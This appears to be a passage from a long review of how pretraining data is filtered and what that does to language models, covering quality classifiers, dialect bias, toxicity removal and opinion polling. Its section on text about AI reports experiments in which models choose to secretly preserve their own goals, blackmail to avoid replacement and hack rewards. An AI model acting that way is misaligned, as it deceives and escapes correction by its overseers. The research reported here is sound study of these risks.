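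Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left about 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text performed about as well as those trained on RefinedWeb, one of the best open corpora at the time. They suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing huge clusters of near-identical documents, and that removing a page's few dozen copies from different crawls can harm performance.

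Deduplicating each crawl separately lets a page count once for every crawl in which it appears, which restores the 20-to-1 advantage of the ten-year page in the example. This advantage seems to improve a model's average performance, since pages that people maintain for years are better than most of those they abandon. But the text that never reappeared would include the founder's account of a failed startup, if it went offline in 2014, along with advertisements and keyword lists. Losing that account would hardly affect scores on benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, because few of their questions are about forgotten companies.

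## What quality filters remove

Developers' quality filters remove most of the text that crawlers copy. Penedo and colleagues had about 36 trillion tokens of English web text after basic filtering. Deduplication and further rules reduced this to 15 trillion in the finished FineWeb corpus. FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset, has 1.3 trillion, less than 9% of FineWeb.

### How a filter decides

Filtering usually starts with language identification. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and developers discard pages that score below a cutoff. The cutoff is 0.65 for FineWeb and 0.99 for C4, an older corpus that uses a different classifier.

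Simple rules about the form of a page come next. Three of FineWeb's rules remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens. They catch menus, product lists and spam, but they would also remove a poem with short lines.

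Penedo and colleagues chose these cutoffs by comparing two versions of the 2013 crawl. They used the version deduplicated across all crawls as their example of low-quality text, so a founder's account of a failed startup would have counted as low quality if the page went offline in 2014.

Many developers then filter pages with a trained classifier. For GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, OpenAI trained one to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher.

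A classifier like GPT-3's has an ideal score, which Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write as follows for equal amounts of reference and web text:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is how common a kind of text is in the reference set, and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. If biographies make up 10% of the reference set and 2% of the web, they score 10/(10 + 2), or 0.83. If personal stories make up 5% of the reference set and 20% of the web, they score 5/(5 + 20), or 0.2. Personal stories score low even though the reference set contains plenty of them, because they make up a larger share of the web.

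A filter of this kind therefore doesn't make a corpus resemble its reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on text selected with increasingly strict cutoffs. The models generally got better at a test of school science, but with most reference sets they eventually got worse at predicting the reference text. In one reference set, the loss rose sharply on the documents that looked most like ordinary web pages.

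### What a cutoff does to a small difference

A quality filter can keep two kinds of text at very different rates even when their scores are very similar. Suppose that accounts of successful projects score half a standard deviation higher on average than accounts of failures, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. A randomly chosen success story would then score higher than a randomly chosen account of failure only 64% of the time. The table shows how the survival rates change as the cutoff rises.

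| Success stories kept | Failure stories kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 1.15 |
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 |

The last column is the factor by which the filter multiplies the odds of success in the text. A loose filter hardly changes these odds, while one that keeps a tenth of the success stories nearly triples the odds. OpenAI reduced this effect for GPT-3 by sampling pages according to their scores, so some low-scoring pages still got in.

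The figure of half a standard deviation is invented. The studies below measured how filters treat different authors, places and subjects, but they didn't compare how filters treat stories of success and stories of failure.

### Places, subjects and occupations

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, re-created GPT-3's filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers. They scored each article by the filter's estimated probability that it was high quality, and matched each school to data about its area.

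In a regression on 968 schools, each of these differences went with an average score about one percentage point higher:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

These effects are small, but they add up. The regression predicts a score about 11 points higher for a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 than for a school of the same size in a fully rural county where the figures are 20% and $200,000. Still, all the characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

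An article's subject made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. The pronoun penalty might affect accounts of failure, since the people involved often write them in the first person.

A high score had little to do with accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, so this filter would not make up for the loss of accurate outlets that block crawlers. When they scored 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended much more on which question the student had answered.

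*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of filters on a wider range of authors. The study collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to identify the site's subject, location and, for individuals, the author's occupation. It then ran ten filters on one other page from each site.

One of the ten was a set of rules that DeepMind wrote for Gopher, a 2021 model. The rules removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. They also removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Many of the pages in the heavily filtered subjects were product lists that had probably accompanied pictures, so the rules were partly working as intended.

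The researchers simulated two cutoffs for the classifiers. When they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, the re-created GPT-3 filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors. When they kept only the highest-scoring 10%, it kept 38% of pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and nearly all the other filters also favored individuals, even when Lucy and colleagues compared sites about the same subject. The researchers had expected organizations to do better, because organizations can pay editors.

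Quality filters could make a corpus less optimistic by removing advertising, which rarely mentions a company's failures. Classifiers based on Wikipedia gave some of their lowest scores to text about real estate, cleaning services and digital marketing. But a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites gave some of its lowest scores to personal blogs, where people may be more candid. It's hard to guess which loss matters more.

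Among pages that had already passed one test for English, a language identifier called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages included a translation or switched between languages. In others, the software apparently misclassified the names of people, places and products as a foreign language. Sites in Asia still got the lowest language scores after controls for subject and length, but there was no significant relationship between a country's scores and its GDP.

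Some of these filters are still in use. FineWeb, for example, uses the Gopher rules and one of the language identifiers that Lucy and colleagues tested. But many newer corpora also use classifiers trained on a model's ratings, as FineWeb-Edu does, and these may keep different kinds of text than the GPT-3 filter did.

### African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. In "He be driving", for example, "be" indicates a habit. An automatic detector flagged 0.18% of the documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

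The last two figures imply that a flagged document was about 30 times less likely than the average FineWeb document to survive the educational filter. However, the detector is unreliable. Three native speakers checked C4 documents it had flagged and found features of African American Language in 45% of those with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which an educational filter ought to remove, so the factor of 30 may be due as much to spam as to dialect.

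The same problem affects the paper's main test of filters. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents that the detector classed as African American Language and as the English typical of white Americans. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. But the test used only documents that the detector classed with a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4, fewer than a third of the documents in that range contained any features of the dialect.

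Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on text that was more certain to be relevant (transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets). Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. But such transcripts are rare online, so the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

Looser filters might not bring in much genuine text in the dialect either. The native speakers found features of the dialect in some C4 documents, but they thought 51% of those documents were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the style in their advertising.

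### The case for filtering

Developers filter text because models trained on filtered text score higher for the same amount of computing. Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a test of school science, it scored 57%, compared with 46%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next best open corpus needed about 300 billion to match it.

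Filtering also helps in languages other than English. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data* compares further training on equal numbers of tokens of filtered and unfiltered Romanian text, and reports consistently better results with the filtered text.

But strict filters also discard a lot of useful text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, note that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another popular corpus, remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for long training runs. They combined several classifiers and relied less on simple rules. A model trained on the best part of their corpus scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM. A model trained on the full corpus only matched the DCLM model, but the full corpus had four times as much unique human-written text as DCLM. If the extra text had been mostly rubbish, the score should have fallen.

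More recently, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Unlocking Latent Value*. They sorted web pages into 200 quality levels and took pages that developers often leave out, from just below the top level. They then selected among these by more specific properties, such as how much reasoning a page contains and whether its information will stay true. Models trained on this selection did 6.7% better on reasoning and 13.7% better on coding than models trained on the top level, measured by their loss on the right answers.

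### What the benchmarks miss

Part of the gain comes from filters that select text resembling the tests. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, using a science test itself as the reference set raised the score on that test the most. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu gives better results on educational tests such as MMLU and ARC. DCLM, whose classifier was trained partly on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, does better on two tests of common sense. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the classifiers that make training most efficient also give the highest ranks to benchmark questions hidden among web pages, which increases the risk that a model has already seen the answers.

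The gains still matter, because a model that knows school science is more useful than one that doesn't. But the tests don't measure what the model has lost. *CuraWeb* (2026) rates FineWeb-Edu highest for overall quality among the corpora it compares, but lowest for subject diversity.

Penedo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on the losses, having measured how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted other kinds of text. The table gives the models' perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

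| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American-aligned English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The educational filter made both kinds of tweets much harder to predict. Perplexity was 2.5 times as high on the African American tweets as on the other tweets before the filter, and 3.0 times as high after it. The filter widened the gap, but most of it came from something else, such as the selection of text for FineWeb or the unusual spelling in the tweets. The researchers didn't test whether either model understood questions in the dialect.

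Adding nonstandard text doesn't necessarily help with dialects. *BERnaT* (Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on standard Basque, on social media posts and historical books, or on both. These were small models for classifying text, and the experiment added sources instead of switching off a filter. For the largest size, training on both raised the average score from 76.8 to 77.9 on tasks in standard Basque and from 73.1 to 73.8 on the other tasks. But the model trained only on standard text did slightly better on a reasoning test in each of three dialects. The smaller models gained little or nothing overall from the extra text.

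Filtering may also reduce local knowledge. When Varshney and colleagues kept only pages that weren't tied to any culture or region, their models improved at reasoning and coding but got slightly worse on MMLU. They attribute the drop to losing text about law, social science and regional history, but don't report separate results for those subjects. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study of models trained on images and captions. In that study, keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centric tests but reduced the models' understanding of other cultures.

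None of these experiments tested the models' beliefs about how often things happen, so they don't show whether filtering changes those beliefs, though it plausibly could. Varshney and colleagues' most effective single filter kept only pages whose information doesn't go out of date, and 89% of the most time-sensitive pages were news or opinion. A corpus without news would have fewer reports of murders, which might improve a model's picture of how people die. It would also have fewer reports of bankruptcies and abandoned projects, but would keep the how-to guides.

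Researchers could test this without training new models, because Penedo and colleagues have published theirs. They could give the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models the same unfinished sentences about causes of death or the survival of new businesses, then compare the probabilities each model assigns to possible endings with official figures. The models are too small to answer many questions well, but they differ only in their training text, so a consistent difference between their answers would be evidence that the filter caused it.

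### Whether filters favor machine-written text

More and more web text comes from language models, and filters may let too much of it through. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average scores from two NVIDIA classifiers rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, which is a large share for filters that accept so few documents.

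The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the style from the effect of having a model write the text. A person who rewrote the same pages in the style of Wikipedia might raise the scores just as much. To find out, researchers could have a model rewrite each page without changing its style, and have people write some of the Wikipedia-style versions.

The ratings that train these classifiers may also be too generous. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 documents by the same criteria as the model, and the students scored them 0.77 points lower on average. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

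Some developers directly train their filters to favor model-written text. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on model-generated instructions and answers as examples of good text. *MiniCPM4* (2025) and *GneissWeb* (2025) also describe classifiers with synthetic text among their examples of high quality. A filter trained this way can give a high score to a page that has a helpful tone but no useful content. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that its classifiers gave high scores to uninformative translated documents, including advertisements. Filtering the translated data again with a language model removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved the results.

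*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) runs online comments by people and by models through standard filters, as a substitute for training a model on them. If the filters favor machine-written prose, a comment could pass without being useful, which is a reason to be cautious about using filters to judge generated text.

Even a filter that only moderately favors machine-written text would change a corpus quickly. If models wrote 20% of crawled text and the filter kept it at twice the rate of human text, a third of the filtered corpus would be machine-written. Developers also add such text on purpose. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used models to rephrase web pages, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

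### How repeated training loses rare text

Training on model output can remove rare text from a corpus even if no filter does, a result researchers often call model collapse. Rare text can disappear by chance or because models produce too little of it.

Chance alone can remove kinds of story from the training text. If a model perfectly learns the frequencies of 1,000 kinds, each making up one text in 1,000, and then writes 1,000 texts, each kind has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never appearing. A second model trained only on those texts can't learn the missing kinds, and more disappear when it writes its own 1,000 texts. On average, 53% of the kinds are gone after two rounds, 63% after three and 84% after ten. The surviving kinds take over the missing kinds' share of the texts, so the loss doesn't make the output any smaller.

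Real corpora are far larger than 1,000 texts, so chance alone would remove only extremely rare material. Models' tendency to favor likely answers is probably a bigger problem. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o proposed null hypotheses about one-fiftieth as often as human authors did. If each new model trained only on the previous model's proposals and repeated that reduction, their share would fall from 1% to 0.02%, and then to 0.0004%.

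Keeping human text in the mixture largely prevents this. If two-thirds of the proposals in every corpus came from people, null hypotheses would never fall below about 0.69% of the total, even if the models contributed none. The rarest ideas would be less common than before, but each new model could still learn them.

This works only if developers can tell which text people wrote. For older events, they can use crawls from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which contain little model-written text. They have no such archive for later events.

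## Removing harmful text and text about AI on purpose

Quality filters remove some authors and subjects by accident, but developers also delete text because of what it says. Researchers can reproduce these deletions exactly, so the deletions are well suited to the two-model comparison described in the first section.

### The word list behind C4

The developers of C4 deleted every page containing a word from a public list of obscene and offensive words. The list's makers intended it for a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a missing word does little harm. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter to find out what it had removed.

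The list deleted 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If listed words appeared at random in harmless writing, on average once every 10,000 words, a 400-word page would have a 96% chance of surviving and a 4,000-word page a 67% chance.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual, and others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample of deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

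The list also removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled white-aligned English. By the odds formula from the first section, this cut the ratio of African American to white-aligned English pages by 38%. But African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus. These removal rates imply that its share would have been only about 0.11% without the list, so most of the scarcity came from earlier stages.

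Some later corpora don't exclude a page for a single word in its text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks 4.6 million domains and scores each web address by the words in it. This filter can let through a medical article with a listed word in its text, but it still removes harmless pages on blocked sites.

### Producing toxic text and recognizing it

Dodge and colleagues measured the word list's effect on the corpus, but not its effect on a model. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list. They scored every page with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text profane, insulting or threatening. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of the corpus that excluded pages scoring above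 various thresholds.

Models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognizing toxic text. The models that recognized it best were trained on text from which an inverse filter had removed the least toxic pages. The researchers trained every model further on labelled examples before testing recognition, but this evidently didn't make up for everything the filter had removed.

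Toxicity filters also made the models worse at answering ordinary questions. The table shows the change in average score on a large set of question-answering tests, relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Filter | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest toxicity filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Medium toxicity filter | 86% | −1.2% |
| Strictest toxicity filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Inverse toxicity filter | 92% | +1.7% |
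| Strictest quality filter | 46% | +0.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the losses may come from having less training text. The last two rows make this less likely, since both models improved with less text. A better explanation may be that toxic pages include a lot of good writing. In the Pile, another open corpus the researchers studied, books had more profanity and sexual content than any other source but also ranked near the top for quality.

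### Training on toxic text

A model that has seen little toxic text may not represent toxicity clearly, which would make toxicity hard to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points.

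The reasoning behind the experiment is geometric. A language model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other concept j

where v(i) is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept i. The value is 0 if that direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the directions for toxicity and medicine had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity would also push them 0.8 units away from medicine, and the model might get worse at discussing illness.

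In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, the features with little training data were the most entangled. Adding data about them reduced their entanglement towards the average. Nobody can list all the concepts in a real language model, so for the OLMo models the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from each attention head, one of the model's internal components. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the model trained on none. But that model also had more heads whose classifiers were highly accurate, and those heads matter most for controlling a model.

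Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One of them, steering, shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' text for one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
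| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment then left it less toxic than the model trained on clean text. Strong steering made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web text, so weak steering is the fairer comparison. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88).

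The size of the benefit depended on the treatment. Training on example answers, a standard part of post-training, left a gap of less than two points. The benefit stopped growing when 4chan text reached a share of about 10% to 15%, and larger shares made the treated models more toxic again. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to get harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be chance.

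These results suggest why a model may need examples of what it should avoid. To avoid toxic text, a model has to tell it apart from text that only mentions the same subjects, and it can't learn to do that without examples of both. Developers can use this distinction to suppress toxicity, but without further treatment, a base model trained on the same data produces more abuse.

### Deleting harmful text or explaining it

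Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that the corpus should be cleaned because post-training hides harmful behavior without removing it, so even innocent further training can bring it back. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different corpora and gave them all the same safety training, after which nearly all their answers to harmful requests were safe. They then trained the models further on school mathematics and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

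| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten versions of moderately harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals based on the most harmful pages | 25.1% |
| The same plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Deletion alone made the model slightly worse. A rise of five points in small models might not recur in a second training run, but there is no sign of the improvement a developer would want from discarding so much text. The gains came from the text the researchers added. In one example, a language model rewrote a web page about a postcard of a lynching as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

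Maini and colleagues reduced compliance further, to 8.4%, by inserting a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This works only because the model has seen harmful text with the tag attached. When the researchers introduced the same tags after pretraining instead, compliance was about 30%.

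Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues agree that models benefit from exposure to harmful material, but they disagree about what form it should take. Li and colleagues used raw forum posts, while Maini and colleagues mostly used explanations, refusals and labels. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model. The studies also measured different things, and their results can't be compared directly because a polite answer can still give instructions for a crime.

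### Text about AI systems

Training corpora also contain text about AI, including science fiction about murderous robots and technical papers about systems that deceive their developers. If a model learns from this text how AI systems are expected to behave, and then behaves that way, the warnings could help cause the behavior they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

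In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first corpus was unfiltered. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove any page with a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "transformer", and any page that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This removed about 9% of the text, which they replaced with repeats of other pages. The list was deliberately broad and also removed a news story about a robot that looks for land mines. The other two corpora were unfiltered, but about 1% of each consisted of invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems faced serious temptations. The systems behaved badly in one corpus and well in the other.

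Each model answered questions as an AI system choosing between two options. In one question, it could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or to secretly preserve its own. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the questions drawn from articles about AI safety, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option.

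| | Articles, base model | Textbooks, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbooks, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points in the base model, but by only 4 or 5 points after post-training. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, most of which remained after post-training. When the corpus already included the good examples, filtering it made no consistent difference after post-training.

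Part of the effect of filtering may come from models choosing an option because of its position. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so if a model sometimes chose the first option regardless of its content, its measured rate would move towards 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position. With most prompts, though, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If a model chose it 60% of the time, a true rate of 31% would be measured as about 35%, so this bias probably explains a small part of the gap.

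The result for bad examples is harder to interpret. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout training did better than the unfiltered one, much like in the experiment with 4chan. But when Tice and colleagues added bad examples only in the last 1% of training, the base model chose misaligned options 73% of the time, and still did so 46% of the time after post-training. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

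The good examples also resembled the test. The researchers generated an average of 2,815 examples for each article question, and the textbook questions, though new, had the same format. Adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion instead had a much smaller effect. The model may have learned what an AI system does in that kind of dilemma rather than a general disposition to behave well.

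Tice and colleagues still see a use for removing text that contains dangerous knowledge. For example, a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model detect when it is being monitored. They cite earlier work in which careful filtering kept models from learning specific technical topics. The case for deletion is stronger here than for toxic text, because the developer wants to keep the information out of the model, and adding explanations wouldn't do that.

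### Replications and criticism

Other researchers have found that training on text about AI can change a model's behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. In that study, models hacked rewards more after training on claims that language models often do so, and less after training on claims that they rarely do.

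But the effect may not extend to the situations that matter most. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a partial replication with a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers used about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad examples for midtraining, a stage between the main part of pretraining and post-training. All the models then learned to reason about mathematics and code.

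On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In most of the seven chat-based tests, the models trained on good and bad examples behaved similarly. The model trained on good examples did better in a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the one trained on bad examples did better in a test of concern for people's wellbeing. Both did at least as well as a model trained without the extra examples. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three performed about equally on average.

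OpenAI suggests that either kind of example may have made the subject of misbehavior more salient and so helped the model learn good conduct later. That would fit the benefits of exposure in the earlier experiments. But the replication added the text only late in pretraining, used one collection of documents and left out safety training, so it doesn't show that a developer's full training process would erase the effect.

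In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training overrides the effects of such text. They invented a trading company whose dispatchers choose ships either by a charter of fair rules or by profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples of decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

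The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still reproduce the rules, and its answers in conversation still expressed a preference for them over profit. As with causes of death, what a model can state does not reliably predict what it does in a task.

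In another experiment, the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on text about the charter raised the model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller when the text described those rules without showing anyone following them. Baines and colleagues conclude that such text helps when post-training points the same way but can't make up for what post-training leaves out. The company in the study is fictional, so the model had no other text about it. Habits that a real corpus reinforces in millions of places may be harder to override.

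### Why the results can't be scaled down

These experiments show that the composition of a corpus can change what a model does, and that the change sometimes persists after post-training. This answers the causal question from the first section, at least for small and medium-sized models. The experiments don't show how much damage ordinary survivorship does, because it changes a corpus far less and in ways that are harder to study.

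The size of an effect depends on how far selection shifts the text and on how strongly a model responds to the shift. The experiments measure the response to very large shifts, such as removing nearly all text about AI or adding thousands of documents about each test question. The effects of smaller shifts may not be proportionally smaller. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of toxic text grew at first and then shrank as its share increased. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, 500 million tokens of examples at the end of training changed the base model more than 5.5 billion spread throughout. A small shift could therefore have almost no effect, or a disproportionately large one if it affects the last text used in training.

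The experiments also remove or add whole subjects, while survivorship usually changes the proportions within a subject. A closer test of survivorship would keep the amount of text about AI fixed and vary only the ratio of reports of failure to reports of success. People have little reason to write about a chatbot that did what they asked, so the true ratio would have to come from something like a random sample of usage logs. Researchers could then train models at the true ratio, at the ratio in the web crawl and at several in between.

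Even that test would cover only part of the text. A corpus can misrepresent how often real chatbots deceive their users, because that behavior has a true rate. Stories about computers that murder astronauts are invented, so they have no true rate to be compared with. If these stories make models behave worse, the cause is what people chose to imagine, and correcting for missing cases would not remove it.

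## Whose opinions and values the surviving text carries

Pollsters regularly ask representative samples of people what they think, so researchers can put the same questions to a language model and compare the answers. They can't make a similar comparison for stories about murderous computers, which have no true rate. A poll can show how common a view is, but not whether it is right.

### Comparing a model with a population

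Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole US sample and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 1% of the answers two places along the scale counts as twice as much work as moving them one place. For a question with N possible answers, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score is

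alignment = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

averaged over all the questions. "Alignment" here only means similarity of answers. The table shows an invented question about how much people trust scientists, with the answers in percent.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Model A | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Model B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0.80 |
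| Model C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Model D | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

Models A and B both have 20 percentage points in the wrong place. A's are one step away and B's are three, so the distances are 0.2 and 0.6. Model C treats every answer as equally likely and still scores better than B. Model D always answers "a fair amount", which is exactly the average human answer, but it gets the lowest score because its answers don't vary as people's do.

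A low score can therefore mean that a model's answers tend toward different opinions from the public's, or only that they vary less than the public's. Missing text could cause either problem, but models' tendency to produce likely answers can also reduce variety.

### The studies of 2023

Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models' answers were about as close to the US public's as Democrats' answers are to Republicans' on climate change. The table gives the alignment scores of two OpenAI models.

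| | Very conservative people | Moderates | Very liberal people |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base model) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

The second model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but further from all three groups than the base model was. Much of the difference was probably because its answers were less varied. Models like text-davinci-003, for example, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models poorly matched the views of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons.

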